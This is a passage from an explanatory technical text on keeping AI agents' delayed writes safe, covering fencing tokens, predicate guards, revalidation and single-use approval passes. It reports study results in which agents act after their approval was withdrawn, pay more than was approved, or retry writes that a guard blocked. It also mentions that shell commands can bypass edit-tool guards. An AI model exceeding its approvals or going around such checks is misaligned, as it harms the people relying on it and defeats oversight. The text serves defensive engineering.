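The outage also showed how leases can cause problems when renewals fail. AWS's virtual servers run on physical machines, and a management system has to keep renewing its lease on each machine. The renewals relied on DynamoDB, so when it failed, the leases began to run out, and AWS doesn't start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the system had so many leases to set up again that attempts timed out, and each failure added work to the queue. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

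The opposite problem is a worker that keeps going after its lease has run out. Kleppmann (2016) gives the example of a program that takes a lease on a file, reads it, prepares a change and writes it back. If the program freezes before the write and wakes up after the lease has expired, it still writes its change, even though another program may have taken the lease and changed the file in the meantime. Some programs freeze for several minutes while they free up memory, and the database HBase once had this bug.

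Checking the clock just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data by about 90 seconds.

### Fencing tokens 33 and 34

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up every time somebody takes the lease. The holder sends it with every write, and the storage system remembers the highest number it has seen. If that number is $h$, it accepts a write with token $t$ only when

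$$t \geq h$$

and then sets $h$ to $t$. Equal numbers have to pass so that one holder can write several times. In Kleppmann's example, two programs want to change the same file:

| Event | Highest token seen by storage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 takes the lease, gets token 33 and freezes | None | |
| The lease runs out, and program 2 takes it with token 34 | None | |
| Program 2 writes with token 34 | 34 | Accepted |
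| Program 1 wakes up and writes with token 33 | 34 | Refused, because 33 is lower than 34 |

The storage system can refuse the write without using a clock, even if Program 1 hasn't detected that it lost the lease. But the storage system has to compare the tokens itself. etcd, a service that many systems use to coordinate their programs, provides a small demonstration in which an expired lease leads to a wrong write until the storage program starts checking tokens.

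The number also has to increase. Kleppmann criticised Redlock, a locking method for the database Redis, because it gives each lock holder a unique random value, so the storage system can't determine which of two values is newer.

If program 1 had woken up before program 2's first write, the storage system would not yet have received token 34 and would have accepted program 1's write with token 33. Program 2 might then have overwritten that change with a version based on what it had read earlier. Program 2 can prevent this by sending its token to the storage system before it reads the file.

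Experienced engineers still get this wrong. Eleven days before the AWS outage, a Google engineer explained fencing in the talk *Leader Election* (Medworth, 2025), using a serious outage of a Google service as the example. Google had thought the service was doing everything right.

A fencing token from the lock would not have prevented the AWS outage, though. Enactor A had only just taken the lock when it wrote plan 110, so it would have had the highest token. A fencing token shows whether a worker still has permission to write, but the error at AWS was that the worker wrote an outdated plan. Catching that error required comparing plan numbers.

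### What this means for an agent that resumes

Suppose an agent holding a lease with token 33 is copying customer records into a new database when its machine goes to sleep for the night. The lease expires, and the runtime gives the job to a second agent, which gets token 34 and finishes the copying. In the morning, staff correct some of the new records by hand. Then the first machine wakes up, and its agent tries to write the next record on its list, which would overwrite a correction. If the database compares tokens, it rejects the write because token 33 is older than token 34.

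This part applies directly to agents, and the check has to be in the same place as in ordinary software. Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a check by the scheduler that hands out work isn't enough, because the scheduler may be wrong about which workers are still running, and a late write arrives after its check. The runtime should attach the token to each call so that the model can't miscopy it or lose it in a context summary.

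If the runtime had never started a second agent, token 33 would still be the highest, so the database would accept the first agent's write and the staff's correction would be lost anyway. As Jarmak puts it, the current number only entitles a worker to have its change evaluated. The database also needs a condition on the record itself, such as a version token.

An agent can still make the same mistake after the database refuses its write. If it responds to "token 33 is out of date" by taking the lease again and resending the same change with token 35, the database will accept the change. Like enactor A, the agent then has a fresh lock and an old plan. The runtime can prevent this by making the agent read the record again before it may write with a new token.

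*Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of how agent frameworks continue interrupted work, found that several processes could resume a session from the same saved point, with no limit reached in tests of up to 16. If the saved state includes the token, all the processes have the same number and storage accepts writes from each of them. The runtime therefore has to get a new token every time it resumes a session.

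Lease length is also harder to choose for agents. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system for agents that share documents, with a default write lease of 30 seconds. When the lease was too short, it expired while the model was still generating text, and the system discarded a valid change. The runtime could renew the lease while it waits for the model, but then a stuck agent could hold its lease for a long time.

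Fencing works only where every write goes through the check. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) combines leases and fencing tokens for coding agents that work in parallel, and sends their file changes through one program that checks both. As with the guards on edit tools, the guarantee doesn't cover shell commands that bypass this program.

Most email and payment services don't compare fencing tokens. A runtime can put its own checking program in front of them, but it can't take back a request already sent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore doesn't treat a new token as evidence that the previous worker's action never happened. If the first agent had emailed a customer just before its machine went to sleep, its replacement would have to check for that email before sending another.

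## Which changes should stop a write: the ShiftGuard experiments

A data team keeps dated copies of a dataset, called snapshots, and promotes one when other programs should start using it. An agent reads that a snapshot at version 17 has passed validation and decides to promote it. While the model is generating its response, the version rises to 18, either because validation has now failed or because someone has updated a field for auditors. Only the failed validation is a reason to stop, but a version check blocks the promotion in both cases.

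Zheng and colleagues built a test system called ShiftGuard to measure how much harm these needless refusals do, and what goes wrong when a guard checks the relevant facts instead. The first version of their paper, from September 2026, used a simulator. A revision in November repeated the comparison on PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

### Three guards in SQL

In PostgreSQL, the promotion is a single command. In simplified form, it looks like this:

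```
UPDATE resources
SET fields = fields || '{"promoted": true}', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'snapshot-7'
```

A guard is an extra condition at the end. Each of these lines is a separate guard:

```
AND (SELECT last_value FROM sg_epoch) = 5012
AND version = 17
AND fields @> '{"validation": "PASSED", "promoted": false, "policy": "ALLOWED", "integrity": "OK"}'
```

The top line compares a counter that goes up with every write anywhere in the database, so it stops the write if anything has changed. The middle line stops the write if this record has changed. The bottom line is a predicate check. `@>` means "contains", so the write goes ahead if the record still contains the facts that justify promotion, whatever else has changed. ShiftGuard's predicate guard also checks that nobody has already made the same change.

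| What happens before the write | Version | Has anything changed? | Has this record changed? | Do the facts still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The validation fails | 18 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Someone updates an audit field | 18 | Refuses | Refuses | Promotes |
| A program logs a note in another table | 17 | Refuses | Promotes | Promotes |

None of the three leaves a gap between checking the record and changing it. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that if another program is changing the same record, the command waits for that program to finish, then rechecks its condition on the new version.

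If the condition is false, PostgreSQL changes nothing and reports "UPDATE 0", which is not an error. The runtime has to check that row count, because a tool that looks only for errors would report to the agent that the promotion had succeeded.

### Sixteen operations with harmful and harmless changes

ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations on computing jobs, data pipelines, stored files and access rights. For each one, Zheng and colleagues listed the facts that must be true. Restarting a job, for example, requires its status to be "failed". Granting a role requires an approval, an authorised requester, and a person who does not already have the role.

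The researchers then paired harmful changes with harmless ones. Each of five kinds of problem, such as an outdated reading or a request that timed out after it had taken effect, came in both versions. A condition in which nothing changed brought the total to eleven. They ran each operation 20 times under each condition, for 3,520 trials per guard. The proposed action was always right given what the agent had seen, and the change always arrived inside the gap. A separate program then judged the final data in the database.

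For a second test, Zheng and colleagues recorded 3,456 proposals from three language models. They replayed the same proposals under every guard, so a difference between two guards' results can't come from a model answering differently the second time.

These are the results of the scripted trials:

| Protection | Unsafe writes, of all trials | Harmless changes blocked | Trials that ended safely with the task done |
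|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Has anything changed? | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the facts still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Two of these numbers follow from the design of the experiment. Unguarded writes went wrong 45.5% of the time because five of the eleven conditions contained a harmful change, and the write went wrong in every run of those five. The version guard blocked the write after 80% of the harmless changes because 1,280 of the 1,600 touched the record itself, while the other 320 affected only another table. In a real system, both figures depend on what people and programs change between the agent's lookup and its write.

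The version guard prevented every unsafe write but completed fewer tasks than no guard, partly because each refusal ended the trial. A real agent could read the record again and retry, which would take another model call. The predicate guard did better than the unguarded write partly because the scoring counts a refusal as a success when somebody else has already done the job.

The predicate guard allowed no unsafe writes, but this result needs some caution. Zheng and colleagues wrote the guard and the judging program separately, but for the same tasks and from the same understanding of what could go wrong. The result shows that a guard with a complete list of conditions works, but it doesn't show whether developers will manage to write a complete list.

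Using a larger model didn't remove the need for a guard. Without one, 39.3% of decisions based on the recorded proposals were unsafe, compared with 38.5% and 41.7% for two larger models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The models' own confidence separated safe from unsafe actions about as well as chance, and 87% of proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence levels.

### How needless refusals add up

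Zheng and colleagues also tested changes that arrived at random times. Up to sixteen programs each changed records 20 times a second while agents paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds before writing. In the busiest setting, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when one change in ten was harmless, and 45.5% when seven in ten were. At that higher rate, agents safely completed 77.8% of their tasks with the predicate guard and 33.5% with the version guard.

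With the guard that refuses after any change in the database, they completed 3.5%. Even in a quiet setting, with a single program making changes and a pause of 0.05 seconds, this guard blocked 92.5% of attempts, partly because the test's own preparations raised the counter. It is useful as a limiting case but too strict for any shared database.

Agents usually wait much longer than 0.3 seconds, particularly when a person has to approve the action. If harmless edits reach a record every ten minutes on average and approval takes an hour, the formula used earlier for changing web pages gives about a 99.8% chance of at least one edit during that hour. A version check would then refuse almost every approved action.

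### Checking just before the write

Many tools read the record, confirm that the facts still hold, and then send an unconditional write. In the scripted trials, this was as bad as no check, because the change always landed between the check and the write.

When changes came at random times, a separate check before the write was nearly as good as a real guard. Unguarded writes were unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts, but with the separate check the worst setting had one unsafe write in 400. The program writes less than a thousandth of a second after the check, so a change rarely falls between them.

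A separate check is therefore well worth having when a service offers no conditional writes. It works better the sooner the write follows the check. If the model reads the result of the check before it sends the write, the gap between them is back to several seconds.

PostgreSQL can also protect the two steps by putting them in one transaction, a group of commands that takes effect together or not at all. Zheng and colleagues tested two ways to do this, and neither allowed an unsafe write in the scripted trials:

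- In PostgreSQL's strictest mode, Serializable, the database cancels a transaction that conflicts with another, and the program starts it again. The median time was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the predicate guard.
- With a row lock, the program locks the record, checks it, writes and releases the lock, which took 0.52 milliseconds.

The row lock had the highest share of safely completed trials, 89.8%, because it made the competing change wait until the agent had finished. A trial therefore counts as safe even if the snapshot's validation fails just after its promotion. The snapshot is still bad, but no check before the write could have detected that.

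These delays are negligible next to a model call. The model call should stay outside the transaction, because an open transaction can hold locks and may still end in a conflict after the wait. The PostgreSQL documentation advises against leaving connections idle inside a transaction longer than necessary.

### Who holds the version number

A version guard needs the version number of the record the agent saw. In one form, the model wrote that number into its proposal. In the other, the runtime recorded the number when it fetched the record and attached it to the write.

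When the model supplied the version number, an average of 4.9% of decisions across the three models led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the runtime supplied it. All the unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a version other than the one it had been shown, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B had no unsafe writes.

It may seem odd that a wrong number could do harm, since it ought to match nothing. But version numbers usually go up by one, so a model that is off by one can hit the new version exactly:

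| Snapshot when the write arrives | Number the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 17, still valid | 17 | Promotes the snapshot |
| Version 17, still valid | 18 | Refuses a valid promotion |
| Version 18, validation failed | 17 | Refuses, as it should |
| Version 18, validation failed | 18 | Promotes a failed snapshot |

Zheng and colleagues don't say why a model would write 18. One possible reason is that an update involves both the old and new version numbers. In the sample code in AWS's *Optimistic locking with version number*, the program sends the version it expects to find and the next one, which it will store. A model writing such a request could easily put the new number where the old one belongs.

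A long hash would make a lucky match almost impossible, but it would miss a change that was later undone (the ABA problem). A counter detects such changes, and if the runtime holds the number, a counter also avoids lucky matches.

The problem may be small in stronger models. When Zheng and colleagues collected proposals again on other hardware, the 27- and 31-billion-parameter models produced unsafe writes in 1.1% and 0.1% of decisions, respectively. They did not test any leading commercial models. Still, the runtime can do this bookkeeping without error.

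The runtime also has to record the number at the right time. Glean, which sells AI assistants for workplaces, documents a tool for changing files on GitHub. The tool accepts the hash of the file version the agent read. If the agent omits the hash, the tool fetches the current one just before writing, and Glean warns that this may overwrite other people's changes.

A hash fetched just before a write nearly always matches. If the agent reads a file at 9:00 and a colleague edits it at 10:00, a write at 11:00 using a hash fetched at 11:00 will go through and erase the colleague's edit. The hash has to come from the read that the decision was based on. When a person approves the action, it has to come from the read that supplied the details in the approval request.

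### Five hazards outside the conditions

A predicate guard checks only what its author thought of. To test this, Zheng and colleagues added five harmful changes that their conditions didn't cover, and ran each 20 times:

| What happens after the agent has looked | Where the change is stored | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same dataset | Same record | Refuses | Writes |
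| The approval for a new role expires | Same record | Refuses | Writes |
| Another replacement of the same password or key starts | Same record | Refuses | Writes |
| A job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete | Another table | Writes | Writes |
| The quota for extra computing power runs out | Another table | Writes | Writes |

The predicate guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record, without anyone having to foresee them.

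Conditions can also be left out by mistake. With the recorded proposals, removing the check on permissions made 8.0% of decisions unsafe, removing the facts about the item's status made 6.4% unsafe, and removing the check that the change hasn't already happened made 4.0% unsafe. Removing the integrity check caused no unsafe decisions, because the check for an earlier change caught the same cases. When Zheng and colleagues removed both, some cases that either check alone would have stopped got through, so a test that removes one condition at a time can make a condition look unnecessary.

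A wrong condition can be as bad as a missing one. When the guard read permissions from an outdated copy, it missed every permission withdrawn since the copy was made.

The version guard's mistakes are therefore needless refusals, which somebody will notice and complain about. The predicate guard instead allows some writes it should have stopped, and these may go unnoticed for weeks. For a rare action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer's data, a needless refusal does less harm than a wrongly allowed write.

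Zheng and colleagues did not test a middle way, in which the developer lists the fields that never matter, such as audit notes or view counts, and the guard blocks the write if any other field in the record has changed. The audit update would not stop the write, but the three unforeseen changes to the record would. If someone added a new field later, a change to it would also stop the write until the developer added that field to the list.

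### Deleting a file that has just come into use

Neither guard stopped the deletion of a file that a job had started to use. ShiftGuard keeps the file's record in one table and the list of jobs that use each file in another. The agent reads that the file has no users and decides to delete it. A job then adds itself to the list. The file's record doesn't change, so it has the same version and still shows zero users.

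The obvious repair is to include the list in the condition: delete the file if its record allows it and no entry in the list refers to it. This works if the job has finished adding itself before the deletion starts. It fails if the two overlap:

1. The job locks the file's record and adds itself to the list, but hasn't yet made this change final.
2. The deletion starts. It takes its view of the list at this moment, when the job's entry is not yet visible, and then waits for the lock.
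3. The job makes its change final and releases the lock.
4. The deletion continues with the view of the list from step 2, finds no users and deletes the file.

This follows from PostgreSQL's default mode. A command that has to wait for a row rereads that row afterwards, but it doesn't pick up changes made to other rows in the meantime.

Zheng and colleagues fixed this by splitting the deletion into two commands. The program first locks the file's record, waiting if necessary. Once it has the lock, it sends a second command that deletes the file only if the list is empty. Each command gets a new view of the database, so the second command's view includes the job's entry.

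They ran 100 trials in each situation. The numbers show how often the program deleted a file that was in use:

| Condition for deletion | Job added itself before the deletion started | Job and deletion overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| File's own record | 100% | 100% |
| Own record and list of users | 0% | 100% |
| Lock first, then own record and list of users | 0% | 0% |

All three deleted the file correctly when no job was using it. The lock raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

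The lock works only if every program that adds an entry to the list also takes the lock. A job that writes to the list without it could still add itself between the check and the deletion. PostgreSQL's Serializable mode should prevent the error without an explicit lock, but only if the jobs and the deletion both use it. Neither method works for facts stored in another company's system.

### Conditional writes in cloud services

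Many cloud services offer conditional writes, but they differ in what a condition can check. According to AWS's *How to perform conditional deletes*, Amazon's file storage service, S3, accepts HTTP's If-Match header with an ETag for deletions.

The client may also send an asterisk instead of a tag. S3 then checks only that the file exists, and deletes it even if its contents have changed. A tool that always sends the asterisk appears to make conditional deletions but has no protection against stale references.

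The owner of an S3 bucket can require the header on every deletion, as AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025) explains. S3 enforces the rule itself, so an agent can't get around it with a shell command, the way it can get around a guard in an edit tool.

For new files, AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes the opposite header, If-None-Match, which makes a write fail if a file with that name already exists. An agent should use it when saving a report under a name it believes is unused.

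DynamoDB accepts conditions on an item's contents, so a developer can choose between a version check and a predicate check. For facts stored in other items, AWS's *TransactWriteItems* describes a request that combines up to 100 actions, which all succeed or fail together. One type of action, ConditionCheck, tests a condition on another item without changing that item, even if it is in another table.

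Each ConditionCheck has to name the item it tests. "No job uses this file" can't be a condition, because the names of future jobs are unknown. The developer would have to keep a separate item for each file that counts the jobs using it. Each job would increase that count in the same request that adds the job, and the deletion would go through only if the count is zero.

AWS recommends version checks when conflicts are rare and repeating a failed write takes little work. For an agent, repeating a write may require another model call and another approval, so a needless refusal wastes more work than it would for an ordinary program. AWS also warns about tables with copies in several regions, where the later of two simultaneous updates overwrites the other. A condition that was true in one region may therefore not protect the final result.

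### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal prevents one write, but the agent then decides what to do next. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that a guard had blocked their action and recorded whether they tried it again. They used only cases with a harmful change, in which no retry could be right. There were 1,839 cases for each kind of notice:

| What the notice contained | Agent tried again |
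|---|---|
| The version has changed, with data from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition no longer holds, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 26.9% to 1.2% as soon as it received current data. Llama-3.2-3B still tried again in 86.7% of cases after receiving current data, and its rate fell to 13.3% only when the notice mentioned a failed condition. Naming the condition lowered the average by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference worth acting on.

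Retrying was always wrong in this test, so an agent that gave up after every refusal would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't show whether detailed notices also help agents continue after a harmless change.

Retrying is more dangerous with a version guard than with a predicate guard. If the agent rereads the failed snapshot, gets version 18 and sends the promotion again, the version matches and the database accepts it. The predicate guard would reject it again because the validation is still "failed".

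Ordinary programs can make the same mistake. AWS's sample code for DynamoDB sells fruit from a table that lists ten bananas at version 1. If the version has changed, the program reads the item again and retries the sale with the new version, making up to three attempts in total. Suppose it is selling eight bananas when another customer buys five. The first attempt fails, the second uses version 2 and succeeds, and the table now lists minus three bananas. Requiring at least eight bananas in stock would have stopped this sale, but would have allowed it if the other customer had bought only two.

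*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for coding agents. When STORM refuses an edit, it gives the agent the file's current content, the differences from the version the agent last read, and a list of other files the agent has read that have since changed. The agent can then revise its plan without reading everything again. STORM also reserves the file for that agent for a short time, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

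Similarly, a DynamoDB request can include an option to return the item's current values if its condition fails. The runtime can pass those values to the model along with the failed condition. Even with the most specific notice, Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 4.6% of cases, so the guard has to check every new attempt as strictly as the first.

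## A refund approved before the facts changed

An online shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to 100 pounds. A customer reports that an 80-pound product arrived defective. The agent reads that the courier delivered the order, that a defect report is on file and that nobody has paid a refund yet. It therefore proposes to refund 80 pounds and waits for a manager's approval. These facts can change while it waits.

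Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use this refund to explain ATR, a system that checks whether a waiting action is still justified. (They are a different team from the developers of CoAgent.) Each of the five changes below raises a version number, so a guard that stops after any version change would stop the refund every time. ATR's response depends on what changed:

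| Change while the agent waits | What it means for the refund | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | No reason for the refund depends on the name | Refresh |
| The limit falls from 100 to 90 | 80 pounds is still within the limit | Keep |
| The customer withdraws the defect report | The refund has lost its justification | Replan |
| The limit falls from 100 to 50 | The agent may no longer pay 80 pounds | Block |
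| A colleague pays the refund | A second payment would be a duplicate | Block |

"Keep" means the refund goes ahead as proposed. "Refresh" means ATR first updates details such as the name in the confirmation message. "Replan" means the model drops this refund and reconsiders the customer's case. "Block" means ATR doesn't send the payment. If several changes arrive together, the strictest response applies.

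The developer decides in advance whether a failed condition leads to replanning or blocking. Blocking is for permissions, safety, legal rules and actions that nobody can undo. It also applies if ATR can't check such a condition, for instance because the service that stores the limit is down. A block stops only the agent's payment, so if the limit is now 50, a manager with a higher limit can still pay the customer.

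The refresh response also depends on the developer's judgment. If the shop sent refunds as cheques made out to the customer's name, a new name would be a reason to ask the manager again.

### Recording why the agent wants to act

ATR needs the reasons for an action in a form that ordinary code can test. For the refund, it works like this:

1. When the agent reads the order and the limit, ATR stores each value with the version of the record it came from.
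2. When the agent decides on the refund, ATR stores the conditions behind the decision: the order has arrived, the product is defective, nobody has paid a refund, 80 pounds is within the limit, and the agent has permission to pay refunds. Each condition has a small test written by the developer.
3. ATR links each fact to the conditions that use it, and each condition to the waiting refund. If the limit changes, these links lead to the one condition that needs testing again.
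4. Just before the payment, ATR reads the current facts, compares their versions with the stored ones and retests the conditions that a change affects.
5. ATR sends the refund with the version it has just checked, and the order system accepts it only if the record still has that version.

Notices about changes can start a check earlier, but ATR doesn't depend on them, because it reads the facts again in step 4 anyway.

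Suppose the order was at version 11 when the agent read it, and a name change has since moved it to version 12. ATR reads version 12, finds that only the name differs, and sends the refund on the condition that the order is still at version 12. If a colleague pays the refund at that moment, the order moves to version 13 and the system rejects the agent's payment. ATR then checks again, finds the colleague's refund, and blocks the agent's.

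This new version number is safe to use, unlike the file hash that Glean's tool fetches just before a write, because ATR has tested the conditions on the values that came with it.

The model may also write out its reasons in prose. This can help someone who reviews the case later, but ATR never accepts prose as a condition.

### Five assumptions behind the safety claim

Lyu and colleagues argue that a refund can't go through ATR if one of its blocking conditions is false, as long as the final write checks the record on which that condition depends. Their proof makes five assumptions:

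| Assumption | How the refund goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every fact that could affect the action has a link to it | The limit falls to 50, but no link leads from the limit to the refund, so ATR doesn't test it again |
| Each test is correct | The code compares 80 pounds with a limit of 5,000 pence and finds that 80 is lower |
| The version changes whenever a relevant fact changes | After ATR's last check, a colleague marks the order as refunded without raising its version, and the agent pays too |
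| The version sent with the write belongs to the values that ATR tested | ATR tests version 12 but sends the number 13, which already includes the colleague's refund |
| The order system compares the version and makes the change in one step | The colleague's refund falls between the comparison and the payment |

When the researchers removed the only link to a critical fact in 1%, 5% or 10% of unsafe cases, ATR let through 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases, respectively. Almost every missing link led to a wrong action.

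A developer who isn't sure which facts a decision used can link it to everything the model saw. This requires some extra testing and prevents missing links, but it doesn't help when nobody wrote the necessary condition. The predicate guard in the ShiftGuard experiments had the same weakness.

### 210,000 runs of fifteen cases

The evaluation covers three situations: the refund, the repair of a cloud service, and a purchase. Each has five possible changes, two harmless and three harmful. Lyu and colleagues ran these 15 cases 14,000 times each, for a total of 210,000 runs. The runs used no language model. The researchers wrote the conditions by hand and used the same rules to determine which response counted as correct.

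With no check, all 126,000 harmful cases went through. A guard that stops after any version change blocked them all, but also sent all 84,000 harmless cases back for replanning. ATR gave the correct response in every run.

The same rules defined both the conditions and the correct answers, so ATR's perfect score shows only that the program applies its rules correctly. As with ShiftGuard, the results don't show whether a developer would think of the right conditions or how many changes in a real shop are harmless.

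In a smaller test, the program saved its work to a database, closed the connection and resumed after another program had changed the data. ATR again responded correctly in all 100 runs. It tested an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6 for a method that tests them all.

This saves little time. With 4,093 recorded facts, ATR took about 0.01 milliseconds and the full test took 2.6 milliseconds, while a model call takes seconds. These test times exclude fetching current facts over a network, which ATR doesn't speed up because it fetches all the facts an action requires just before acting.

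### When the limit is in another system

A shop might well keep its refund limits in a staff permissions system, separate from its orders. If the limit falls to 50 just after ATR's last check, the order's version doesn't change, so the order system accepts the payment.

Lyu and colleagues scripted this sequence and ran it 100 times. All 100 payments went through when the final write compared only the order's version, and none did when it also compared the limit's version. Both results follow from the design, so they show how the gap works but not how often it causes trouble.

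The final write can make this comparison only if the order system can access the limit's record. Otherwise, ATR notes that the condition is unprotected, and Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking the action if nobody can undo it.

### Approval withdrawn while the agent works

An approval can also change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release. The owner approves the release and then withdraws the approval. The files and their destination stay the same, so a version check passes and the service publishes the release.

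Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, requires a complete justification at the moment a change takes effect. It has five parts:

- The approval still stands.
- The facts it relied on are current.
- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
- The request is exactly what the approval covers.
- Nobody has cancelled the run or branch of work that the request comes from.

A single approval has to meet all these requirements. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A program that checks separately for a standing approval and for an approval of the current version will find approval 3 for the first check and approval 4 for the second, although no standing approval covers version 8.

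To see how agents respond to such changes, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. After the agent had prepared its request or first tried to send it, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. Some agents received no signal, some a notice stating the change, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with a change that was no longer allowed:

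| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of its requests. The status tool helped only when the agent used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with only 12 for Sonnet 5.5. The notice worked much better than the reminder in the clinic experiment, probably because it contained the new fact and wasn't just a request to check.

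Even a good notice can come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the agent had sent the change together with its preparation step, before it could receive the notice.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. When the call then runs, LangChain doesn't check the approval or the data again. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during the pause, all 28 waiting writes went through without a valid approval. In matching runs, a check at the moment of writing blocked all 28. A better model wouldn't help, because the model generates nothing between the approval and the write.

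Agents also exceed approvals they have read correctly. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work. In nine tasks that required approval, 41 of the 255 runs that made a payment did so without approval or for a different amount from the one approved. Gemini 4 Argon made this error in 17 of 64 runs and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one run, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 had approval.

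Ordinary benchmarks can miss such errors. In three customer service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent made its change. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final data.

A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5 had to fix a bug and publish the result after the owner had withdrawn approval for the live system without telling them. When nothing checked the approval, the agent published to the live system in all 12 runs. With a check in place, it never did, and in 11 runs it published instead to a test system that had its own approval, as its instructions allowed.

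### A single-use pass between two systems

The approval may be in one service and the data in another, like the refund limit and the order. Santos-Grueiro built such a pair, with approvals in one service and support tickets in the other. The ticket stayed the same while the approval changed:

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
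| None | Writes | Writes |
| Check of the ticket's version during the write | Writes | Writes |
| New check of both services just before the write | Refuses | Writes |
| Single-use pass | Refuses | Refuses |

Each result was the same in all 15 runs, and every method let valid changes through.

After the agent proposes a change, the approval service confirms that the approval still stands and issues a pass for that exact change, with the ticket's version and an expiry time. The ticket service makes the change and marks the pass as used in a single step. Because the model has finished its work before the pass is issued, the pass only needs to last long enough for the two services to communicate.

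If the owner withdraws the approval after the service has issued the pass, the pass remains valid until it expires. For a pass that lasts $\tau$ seconds and clocks that are each within $\epsilon$ seconds of a common time, the longest possible delay between issue and use is

$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

With a ten-second pass and clocks within 0.1 seconds, an action could therefore happen up to 10.2 seconds after a withdrawal. A shorter pass reduces this risk but may expire before it is used. In a test with sixteen programs working at once on different tickets, about 96% of changes finished when the pass lasted 0.1 seconds, and all of them finished when it lasted one second.

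### When the confirmation gets lost

Suppose the payment service pays the 80 pounds, but the connection fails before its confirmation reaches the agent. If the agent gets a new approval and tries again, the customer may receive 160 pounds.

AID-Guard, a system by Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, allows each approval to cause at most one payment. It handles the refund in four steps:

1. It links the proposed request to the user's approval.
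2. It reserves one use of the approval and issues a single-use permit for that exact request.
3. The program that holds the payment credentials claims the permit, so no other program can use it.
4. That program sends exactly the approved request, and the payment service checks that the data the approval relied on is unchanged.

AID-Guard checks at each step that the approval still stands. A withdrawal of the approval stops the payment if it arrives before AID-Guard has recorded the request for sending. After that, the request may already have been sent, so someone has to find out what happened and, if necessary, ask for the money back.

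If the confirmation gets lost, AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved and checks the original request with the payment service. If the service has paid, the case is closed. If it hasn't, the service must cancel the original request, so that it can't take effect late, before AID-Guard can send a single replacement. If the service can't guarantee that the original won't take effect, AID-Guard doesn't retry, and a person has to settle the case.

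Tong and colleagues tried this with the payment company Stripe, in a mode that moves no real money. All 210 trials of ordinary payments, repeats and conflicts ended as expected. In another 30 trials, they cancelled a payment and confirmed it at the same moment. The payment was cancelled every time, so these trials don't show what happens when the confirmation takes effect instead.

In another test, an attacker took over the agent completely and submitted 44 harmful requests. AID-Guard blocked all of them and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests.

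But AID-Guard made agents less useful. Of 48 harmless office tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without it and 20 with it, while Qwen3 Max completed 42 without it and 25 with it. The approvals listed the exact calls from a reference solution, so AID-Guard refused agents that reached the same goal with slightly different wording. Those refusals accounted for 33 of the 38 extra failures.

In a later run, Tong and colleagues tried looser approvals that left some text open and could be used up to three times. DeepSeek completed 22 tasks, compared with 12 under exact approvals in the same run, and Qwen completed 26, compared with 17. No attack succeeded under either kind of approval. Protection also slowed the system, with a typical call taking 6.8 seconds instead of 2.9, although the program is an unoptimised prototype.

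### What an approval should be tied to

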